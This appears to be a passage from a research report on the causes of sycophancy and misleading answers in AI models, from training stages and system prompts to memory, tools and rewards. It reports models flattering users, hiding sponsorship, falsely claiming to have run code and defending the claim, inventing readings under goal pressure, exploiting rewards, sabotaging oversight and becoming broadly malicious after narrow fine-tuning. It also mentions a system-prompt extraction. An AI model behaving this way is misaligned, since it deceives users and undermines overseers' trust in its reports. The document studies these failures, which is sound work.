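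Nobody ranked answers in this fine-tuning, so a preference for agreement can't have entered at that stage. But developers had already trained all five models to act as assistants, and the warm examples might have strengthened a tendency from earlier preference training. The study shows that SFT can make a model more sycophantic, but not that sycophancy usually starts there.

### Three open models, stage by stage

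To find out when sycophancy appears, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the main checkpoints of three open model families. These were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. They used three tests:

- **Giving way:** The model answers a mathematical or medical question, and the user objects, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of objections that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
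- **Opinions:** The user describes their background and views, then asks the model to take a side on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that take the user's side, so 50% is neutral.
- **Advice:** The user asks for personal advice or makes a statement that contains an assumption. The score averages how often the model validates the user, avoids clear guidance and accepts the assumption.

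All scores in the table are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
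| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the score the model reached after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change over all nine was about 0.3 points.

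Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had its clearest effect on advice, where it raised the scores by 27 to 35 points. On open-ended questions, SFT models validated the user's feelings in 65–84% of answers, compared with 19% for human advisers. Some of the behaviour was present before SFT. Base models accepted the assumptions built into users' statements 71–81% of the time, perhaps because they had learned from text in which people rarely question each other's premises.

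The base scores are less reliable than the others, because base models often produce muddled text. On the advice test, only 15–48% of their answers were coherent and to the point, and the table counts only those. SFT didn't always increase sycophancy. All three models gave way to objections less often after SFT than as base models. But SmolLM3 was also trained on reasoning before SFT, which lowered its rate to 24.5%, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%.

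The 92% figure understates how much preference training mattered in some cases. It compares Tülu 3's opinion score before preference training, 84.8, with its score afterward, 92.0. The base model already scored 72.1, so preference training supplied 7.2 points of a 19.9-point rise, more than a third. Some large changes also don't show up in the advice average. When users described disputes in which a forum had judged them to be in the wrong, preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of validating them from 74.0% to 87.6%. In the same disputes, it raised the rate of avoiding clear guidance by 18 points for OLMo 3 and nearly 16 points for Tülu 3, but the average excludes that measure. SmolLM3 improved on both measures.

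OLMo 3 also became more sycophantic after preference training, during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks of answers. Its opinion score rose by 11.7 points in this stage, more than in SFT and preference training combined, and it gave way to objections 4.1 points more often. Tülu 3 changed little in the same kind of stage. It isn't clear why such rewards would make a model side with a user's politics. The developers released this stage's prompts and rewards but not the model's answers, so Yang and colleagues couldn't examine the rewarded text.

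### What the training examples contain

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers that don't, then scored samples of the training data by how strongly they activated it. SFT and preference data had the same average score for SmolLM3. Preference data scored higher for OLMo 3, and SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from SFT.

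The contents of those datasets make this result hard to interpret. Typical examples from the top-scoring datasets include a summary of an email in which Michael is "pleased with the progress", a calculation about the weight of Mr. Johnson's cows, and the cost of his family's trip to the swimming pool. None of these flatters a user. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words, so the score may partly measure a pleasant tone.

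The number of examples also doesn't reliably indicate their influence. For preference data, the difference between the two answers in a pair matters more than their average score. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. If the score measures sycophancy, the preference data pushed the models towards it. Yang and colleagues say these measurements don't establish causes.

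### Is preference training the main cause?

The models scored high for sycophancy before any preference training, and that training often lowered their scores. These results count against the common view that RLHF is the main source of sycophancy. They are compatible with the weak bias towards agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in human preference data, and with Shapira and colleagues' theory of amplification, in which optimisation increases agreement on some prompts and reduces it on others.

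But testing each checkpoint in turn can't show how preference training would affect a less sycophantic model. A score that is already high has little room to rise. Tülu 3's rate of agreeing with the user on opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, which roughly doubles the odds of agreement. Starting from 30%, the same change in the odds would bring the rate to about 47%, a rise of 17 points instead of 7. Real prompts differ too much for this to be an exact prediction, but it shows how the order of the stages can affect which one seems responsible.

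Preference training may also have influenced the SFT data. Larger commercial models that had already been trained on preferences wrote many of the example answers. An open model that imitates those answers could pick up a bias that came from human judges, and this bias would appear in the checkpoint tests as an effect of SFT. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a separate collection of human preferences and found that it activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data. Like the other scores, this one may partly measure tone rather than sycophancy.

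The three families also share training data. SmolLM3's preference data include Tülu 3's preference mixture, and both SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 used some of Tülu 3's SFT examples. The nine comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent experiments would be.

The preference training also differed from classic RLHF. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO, and SmolLM3 used a close relative of it, so the models learned from fixed pairs of answers rather than from scores on new answers they generated during training. People may not have chosen the preferred answers, either. The name of one SmolLM3 preference dataset lists two models, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, which suggests that its pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak one's. Training on such pairs can't show what models learn from human preferences.

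None of the three open families had a training stage comparable to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, so the results are weak evidence about commercial models trained on user feedback. A direct test would start from two SFT checkpoints, one trained on ordinary demonstrations and one on demonstrations that correct users when they are wrong. Researchers would then train copies of each on human preferences, AI preferences or user ratings, at several levels of optimisation pressure, and compare how much the demonstrations, the feedback source and the optimisation pressure each changed the result.

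## How system prompts, memory and tools produce misleading answers

Comparing checkpoints shows how answers change when the weights change, but the harness can also change an answer while the weights stay the same. Training determines the policy π(y | x, c), where x is the question, y is the answer and c is the context, which is all the other text the harness supplies.

The table lists what a harness can add, with an invented example of how each part could lead to the endorsement.

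| Part of the context | How it could lead to the endorsement |
|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | A travel company tells the assistant to keep customers excited about China |
| Personality | A "storyteller" setting favours the legend over the correction |
| User profile | A stored note records that the user taught the story to schoolchildren |
| Past conversation | The assistant has already endorsed the story and stays consistent |
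| Search results | The top result is a quiz page that repeats the myth |
| Tool outputs | A web page fails to load, and the model makes up what it contained |
| Rules for dropping text | The harness cuts an old message in which the user asked for corrections |

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and any part of it can change the probability of an answer.

### A profile of the user

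Many assistants store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how this affects how often assistants agree with users. They generated 3,298 messages from 953 fictional users, each designed to elicit agreement with a claim that an assistant shouldn't simply accept. They sent these messages to 14 models under 13 conditions. One condition had no added context, and the others added a one-paragraph profile, 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, or both.

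| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile only | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a conversation with the same fictional user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then questions about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Conversation with a fictional user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Questions about maths, science and coding only | −1.45 |

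A profile matching the user increased inappropriate agreement in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the presence of a biography alone doesn't explain the increase. But a conversation with a different fictional user did increase agreement, so personal conversation may make a model more agreeable even when it contains nothing about the person now asking.

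The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. After the technical questions, it still added 3.87 points, raising the change from −1.45 to +2.42. After a conversation with the same fictional user, it added only 1.82 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that distance weakens the profile's influence, and that a personal conversation already reveals some of what the profile contains.

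The user's wording also mattered. Without added context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

Every message and every earlier conversation stayed fixed, and the models wrote only the final answer, so two conditions differed only in their context. But this design leaves out how users react in a real conversation, where they might notice the flattery and object, or become more confident with each reply and make stronger claims. The profiles were also complete and accurate, while an assistant's real memory may be patchy or out of date. Finally, a profile can provide evidence for a user's claims about their own life, so some of the extra agreement may have been more reasonable than the fixed labels indicated.

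Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often memory misleads real users. They also cite *Interaction context often increases sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and colleagues, 2026), which found that models agreed with users more when they had user profiles or earlier interactions.

### The line that OpenAI did not blame

When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt while rolling back its sycophantic GPT-4o update, many people thought the prompt had caused the sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its instructions before and after the change. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published the two versions side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*.

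The earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user over the course of the conversation and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The replacement began, "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause, as Willison noted in an update to his comparison. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt since long before the update to the model. It had seemed the obvious explanation, particularly because an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had posted that the company launched the model update with a system message that had unintended effects. On 30 April, Willison wrote that he had decided to believe that removing the line was part of the fix in the absence of a denial, though OpenAI hadn't confirmed it.

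A new prompt that tells the model to avoid flattery may reduce it whether the flattery came from the old prompt, the reward or the SFT examples. OpenAI wrote that the prompt change quickly reduced much of the negative impact. This is evidence that the change helped, but it doesn't show what caused the flattery.

OpenAI could have tested the old line by running both the updated and previous models with and without it. If the line increased flattery only in the updated model, the cause would be a combination of the line and the new weights. OpenAI reports no such test in its 2 May account, so its denial doesn't settle whether the line made the update's effects worse.

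### Grok and the three lines

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies on X. xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to code "upstream" of the bot. In its apology, quoted by KOST 103.5 in *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

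xAI then ran what it called "multiple ablations", which are tests that remove or change parts of a system to see what each part does. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it identified three lines of the instructions as responsible:

- One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response."
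- The third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and not to repeat information from the original post.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases in order to be engaging, and also made it reinforce opinions that users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The effect depended on what users had written as well as on the prompt. The second line would do little harm under a post about gardening, but in an antisemitic thread, following it would mean matching the antisemites' tone.

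This is the closest thing to a published removal test in either company's account, but xAI's statement gives no results that outsiders could check. It leaves out the test posts, how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line, and whether removing one line would have been enough. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, a press report, points out that the three lines were separate from instructions its reporters had seen added to the bot a day earlier, so outsiders had also been looking at other text.

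Musk's comments fit poorly with the claim that the model played no part. Maginative reported that he wrote that he had worked on the prompt for hours, and that he blamed his difficulties on "too much garbage" in the foundation model. Both explanations may be partly right, since the update could have triggered replies that another model would not have written from the same prompt. xAI removed the outdated code and published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

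The outburst was more abusive than misleading, but changes to the prompt also coincided with changes in what Grok presented as fact. The New York Times asked Grok political questions at different times, and The Decoder summarised the results. After an instruction to be "politically incorrect" appeared in early July, Grok claimed that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. Musk had criticised its earlier answer for repeating "legacy media". By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, though its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. A reader who saw only one answer would not have known that it depended on the instructions Grok had been given that week.

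Web search caused a different problem in the next model, Grok 4. In explanations quoted by Willison, xAI said that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". xAI also said that when users asked for the model's opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The Decoder found no instruction in the system prompt to consider Musk's views, and it cited Willison's suggestion that the model "knows" that xAI made it and that Musk owns xAI.

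The behaviour seems to have come from what the model had learned about xAI, combined with a tool that could look up the opinions of xAI's owner. The system prompt had no faulty line to remove, so xAI added instructions, including one that told the model to base its answers on independent analysis.

### When the instructions serve somebody else

A developer can also give an assistant a reason to favour someone other than the user. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the assistant to prioritise those airlines' flights but didn't require it to. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a preference for familiar brands couldn't explain the results.

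In the first experiment, the assistant had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed wealthy (64.1%) than to those who seemed disadvantaged (48.6%).

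The second experiment came closer to showing deception than the first, since expensive advice isn't necessarily misleading. The user asked to book a particular flight that had no sponsor, and the assistant also knew about a more expensive, sponsored alternative. Every model brought up the alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. An AI judge found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers in any answer. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time and left out the price about 21% of the time.

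Claude 4.5 Opus never hid the price, but about 98% of its answers that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship. For GPT-5.1, the figure was 89%. A customer could read such an answer, check every fact in it and still wrongly believe that the suggestion was impartial. (How often Claude made the suggestion is less certain, because the paper's text gives lower figures than its results table.)

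Many answers also praised the sponsored flight more than the one the user wanted. The researchers assigned sponsors at random, so the sponsored flight should have deserved the more favourable description at most half the time, even ignoring its higher price. Grok 4.1 Fast described it more favourably in about 95% of cases, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

In another test, the researchers varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. They may have been following the suggestion in the prompt without weighing the company's profit. But many already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could not have raised the rate much.

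These results come from simulated bookings, so they don't show how often deployed assistants hide sponsorship. They are consistent with the conflict-of-interest experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which older models also used more misleading language.

Users can counter some of this. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the sponsored-flight test on ten open models and two of the original 23. They report that a user prompt of about 30 tokens asking for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in all twelve. A table makes it harder to leave out an unfavourable price, but users who don't suspect a conflict of interest have little reason to ask for a table.

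### Reports of work that never happened

A harness can also contribute to a false answer by leaving something out. In April 2025, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Transluce tested an early version that had no tool for running code.

The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation, it gave a number that it said was prime and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT". Transluce also found that OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than its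 GPT models did.

Those are the observations. Transluce also suggested several causes, which it could not test because it had no access to the training process:

- **Discarded reasoning.** The harness removed the model's working from earlier turns before the next message. When a user asked how it had found a number, the model no longer had a record and may have invented a plausible one.
- **Rewards for outcomes.** A reward for correct final answers doesn't penalise a false description of how the model reached them. It can also encourage guesses on problems the model can't solve.
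- **Missing tools.** A model that learned to solve problems by running code may continue as if it had run some when the tool is absent.

Discarded reasoning can explain the invented excuses in later turns, but not a false claim in the first answer, because the harness had not yet removed anything. The other two explanations could account for that first claim. A developer could test the effect of discarding reasoning by keeping it in the context and asking the same follow-up questions. If the excuses became much rarer, the missing reasoning was an important cause. Testing the effect of the reward would require new training runs.

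The o3 that OpenAI released differed from the version Transluce tested, at least in its harness. OpenAI describes o3 as having web browsing, Python and other tools, so many users who asked it to run code were asking for something it could do. Transluce's test is therefore a poor guide to how often the released product made the same false claims.

Tools haven't removed the problem in later models. OpenAI still measures deceptive behaviour, and its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists one behaviour found in the earlier GPT-5.1 Thinking as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A record of a tool call shows that the model used a tool, but not whether it was the right one for the task.

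In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research describes GPT-5 giving false reports about equipment readings. When the system prompt contained a strongly worded goal, the model's deception typically came from explicit reasoning that the goal overrode its usual policy of honesty. Without the strong wording, it sometimes found convoluted reasons to report false readings. In one case, it invented a "backup refrigerator" and a temperature for it.

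The weights also mattered in this test. A "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which follows instructions without the usual safety training, was almost always deceptive even when the goal was weak. The older o3 was almost always honest here, although it was more deceptive in other tests. Prompts that reveal deception in one model may therefore reveal little in another.

### Testing one line at a time

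Prompts are the easiest part of the system to test. A developer can delete a line, keep the weights and everything else in the context the same, and compare the answers. If misleading answers become less common, the line contributed to them in that context. This test takes minutes, while removing a group of training examples and retraining the model could take weeks.

But the test needs many answers, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A few screenshots from before and after a change aren't enough. If a line raises the rate of misleading answers from 10% to 15%, a tester needs about 700 answers with the line and 700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

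Lines in a prompt can also work in combination. In an invented example, a model endorses the Great Wall story 5% of the time with neither of two lines in its prompt, 8% with only the first, 9% with only the second and 40% with both. Deleting the first line lowers the rate by 31 points, and deleting the second lowers it by 32. These drops total 63 points, but adding both lines raised the rate by only 35. Most of the effect requires both lines, so these tests alone provide no correct way to divide it between them. xAI's three lines may have worked together like this, but its statement doesn't include the numbers needed to tell.

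The exact wording of an instruction may matter less than its meaning. Wu and colleagues reworded their sponsorship prompt in two ways and found no statistically significant difference from the original (p = 0.90 and p = 0.66). This makes it less likely that a single phrase produced their results, though averages across many models could hide changes in individual ones. A developer who deletes one line may find that another line with the same meaning has a similar effect.

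The same instruction can have opposite effects on different models, so reading a prompt is not enough to predict how a model will respond to it. When Wu and colleagues told the assistants to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, in many cases over 90% of the time. When told to act only in the company's interest, Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended the sponsored flight less often than it did with no such instruction.

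OpenAI writes in its GPT-5 system card that system prompts are easy to change but have less influence than post-training, the training that follows pre-training. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 with a reward based on how sycophantic its answers were. The Meta results suggest that such comparisons depend on the model, since the same kind of profile barely affected Claude 4.6 Opus but changed GPT-4o Mini's rate by more than 20 points.

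Users usually can't run these tests, because they don't see the system prompt, the stored profile or the text that the harness has dropped. To see ChatGPT's system prompt, the public relied on a hacker's extracts. Willison argued that OpenAI should publish its prompts, as Anthropic does. Publishing them still wouldn't reveal each user's memory and search results, and developers can change the prompt or withdraw the model at any time. Maier and colleagues tried to repeat Wu and colleagues' flight experiment in May 2026, a month after it was published, but could access only two of the original 23 models.

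## Why no single line, example or reward contains the behaviour

A developer can delete a line from a system prompt and see within minutes what changes, but training seldom leaves anything so easy to delete. "What caused it?" can also mean four different things, so if an assistant endorses the Great Wall story, the answer depends on which meaning the person asking has in mind.

| Question | Where to look |
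|---|---|
| Which code ran? | The general program that computes every answer, true or false |
| Which data or reward taught it? | Pre-training text, demonstrations, preference records and reward scores |
| Which internal computation produced it? | The network's activity while it wrote this answer |
| Which human decision allowed it? | Choices about data, rewards, tests and release |

With Volkswagen's emissions software, someone can answer the questions about code and computation by pointing to one routine, and the question about decisions by naming the people who approved it. With a language model, someone can know exactly which code ran and still not know the answer to any of the other three questions.

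Training code is quite readable, but the same code produces very different models from different data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of medical, legal or security advice. One version of each dataset contained sound advice and the other subtly harmful advice. They then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects. The models trained on harmful advice gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, while those trained on sound advice did so at most 0.4% of the time.

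### Small changes to billions of weights

Each training example changes a great many weights by a tiny amount. Let f measure a behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model endorses the Great Wall story. One training step on an example with loss L changes f by about

−η · Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ) · (∂L/∂wᵢ),

where η is the step size and the sum covers every weight wᵢ. Each term multiplies the behaviour's sensitivity to one weight by the example's sensitivity to the same weight. In a model with 8 billion weights, the sum has 8 billion terms, and hardly any of them matters alone. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe the resulting signal as noisy, and point out that a change to one weight has no clear connection to a particular piece of knowledge.

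The sum can be positive even for an example that never mentions China. A demonstration in which the assistant warmly confirms a user's correct idea about brewing tea might make the endorsement slightly more likely. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a similar dataset as a test case for sycophancy. In every training example, the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it, so the dataset contains no sycophantic answers. The researchers then check whether the model also confirms wrong answers.

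The weights that training changes also affect other behaviours. Vetter and colleagues examined their models with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separate features that people can often describe in words. Fine-tuning changed the average strength of 7–27% of the features, depending on the model and layer. Of the features that differed most between the harmful-advice and sound-advice models, the majority had no obvious connection with harm and responded to things like the structure of a conversation or particular tokens. Undoing every change would therefore also remove much that has nothing to do with the bad behaviour.

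### Why removing one example changes nothing

Many examples can teach a model the same thing. Suppose a model always corrects the Great Wall story at first, and each of 50 similar demonstrations cuts the remaining chance that it does so by a tenth. After k demonstrations, the model endorses the story with probability 1 − 0.9^k.

| Demonstrations kept | Model endorses the story |
|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% |
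| 49 | 99.4% |
| 25 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 41.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing any one demonstration lowers the rate by less than 0.06 percentage points. The 50 separate removals add up to less than 3 points, but removing all the demonstrations together lowers the rate by the full 99.5 points. An investigator who removed and restored them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Separate deletions understate the combined effect here, but they can also overstate it, as in the example with two prompt lines.

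The redundant examples needn't look alike or come from the same training stage. The demonstrations might include flattering feedback on a poem, while the preference records favour agreement in marriage advice. A developer who discarded all the preference records could still end up with a sycophantic model.

Rewards can also combine in ways that separate tests miss, as OpenAI suspected of the changes in its April 2025 GPT-4o update.

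### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, over several generations, ChatGPT models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The habit was harmless, but it shows how a reward can teach something its designers never considered.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures in its replies asked colleagues to include those in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

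With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from an optional personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt instructed the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor, but the published parts do not mention creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across its responses.

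The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Under Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula, training should therefore make these words more common.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training went on, creature words also increased in answers without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. This would happen if training raised a rare word's log-odds by the same amount in both settings. The model used the same weights in both, and apparently learned a general tendency to use creature words that the prompt only strengthened.

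Reusing model outputs as training data may have spread the habit further. When developers use a model's answers as SFT demonstrations, a tic rewarded in one stage of training can become an example that a model learns to imitate in another. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were overused, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

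OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

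The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the habit is strong but indirect. OpenAI compared scores and counted words, but it didn't report a training run that left out only the reward. It also didn't estimate how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from recycled answers.

Still, the investigation had several advantages. A program can count the word "goblin" in millions of answers, most of the mentions came from one setting with its own reward, and the company could compare answers from the training run itself. Misleading answers are much harder to count, because someone has to identify what the user believes, find out whether it is true and decide whether the answer endorsed it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI graders often disagree about individual answers. It also isn't obvious how much agreement to expect, because users are often right, whereas an assistant rarely needs to mention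 goblins.

### From bad advice to general malice

The goblins remained recognisable as they spread, but training on a narrow task can also produce behaviour that looks quite unlike the training data. Betley and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of the answers advocated enslaving humans.

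Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the effect and extended it to advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Only models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, one model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones, so a dataset that seems only unreliable can do at least as much damage as one that looks dangerous.

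Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding inaccurate answers. It had no bad answers from another model to imitate, only scores for its own, but it still became misaligned in many of the tests. The researchers take this as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find a candidate for that representation, which they called the "toxic persona" feature. It was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. One explanation is that pre-training associates bad advice with a certain kind of character. Strengthening that character helps the model reproduce the bad advice, but also brings in the character's other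 habits. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the model's rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning.

Tracing such a feature back to its training data is harder. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did change their behaviour. The form of the text or the language model's phrasing must therefore matter as well as the subject.

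In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry questions with human-written answers from an online forum. Training on the answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, so the effect doesn't require data written by a language model. This makes the question-and-answer form a likelier explanation than machine phrasing. But the most upvoted answers also caused some misalignment, which is hard to explain by a toxic persona. Another possibility they discuss is that further fine-tuning partly overwrites a model's earlier safety training.

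Ordinary preference data contain far fewer bad answers than these experimental datasets, and Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the share of incorrect examples. In one of their tests, a model that had learned to exploit rewards on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although it did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The experiments are weak evidence that a mild bias towards agreement makes an assistant malicious. But they do show why searching the training data for the final behaviour can fail, since a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, which the advice never mentioned.

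### Traits that pass through numbers

A careful mechanic could spot the bad car advice, but a reader could not spot the trait in the training data used for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt stating that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts as the same model without the prompt. After fine-tuning, it names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

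Nief and colleagues used 10,000 such examples and found that the effect was fragile. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before training and 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. But when the researchers tested it without the standard system prompt used in training, the rate was only 12.9%. The effect also depended on the training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

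*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes that LoRA is necessary, reporting transfer without it, and even between models with different starting weights, training texts, sizes and architectures. The study used base models, while Nief and colleagues used chat models, so each finding may hold in its own setting. But together they don't support a general claim that subliminal learning is merely a product of LoRA.

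Meaningful text can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about something else, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student received no text from a teacher. It wrote numbers or made-up syllables, and a judge model that preferred a particular animal scored them. The student's preference moved towards that animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one. A covariance between the judge's scores and the student's tendencies transferred the preference, much as in Shapira and colleagues' theory. The researchers detected no transfer when they used other data or another model to give the judge the same preference, so the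 effect is easy to disrupt.

These experiments mostly concern favourite animals and don't show how much sycophancy spreads this way. But they suggest that filtering a model's outputs may not remove all of its habits. Deleting every mention of goblins from answers reused for training might leave other patterns that make the new model more likely to mention goblins. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student may also pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's exact one, so a test for the original trait could miss it.

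### Habit, helpfulness or a high score

Even complete training records might not explain why a model gives a particular answer, because different mechanisms could produce the same words. An assistant could endorse the Great Wall story out of a learned habit of continuing in the user's direction. It could also do so because it represents the user as wanting the story, or because it represents the process that scores its answers and chooses what would score well.

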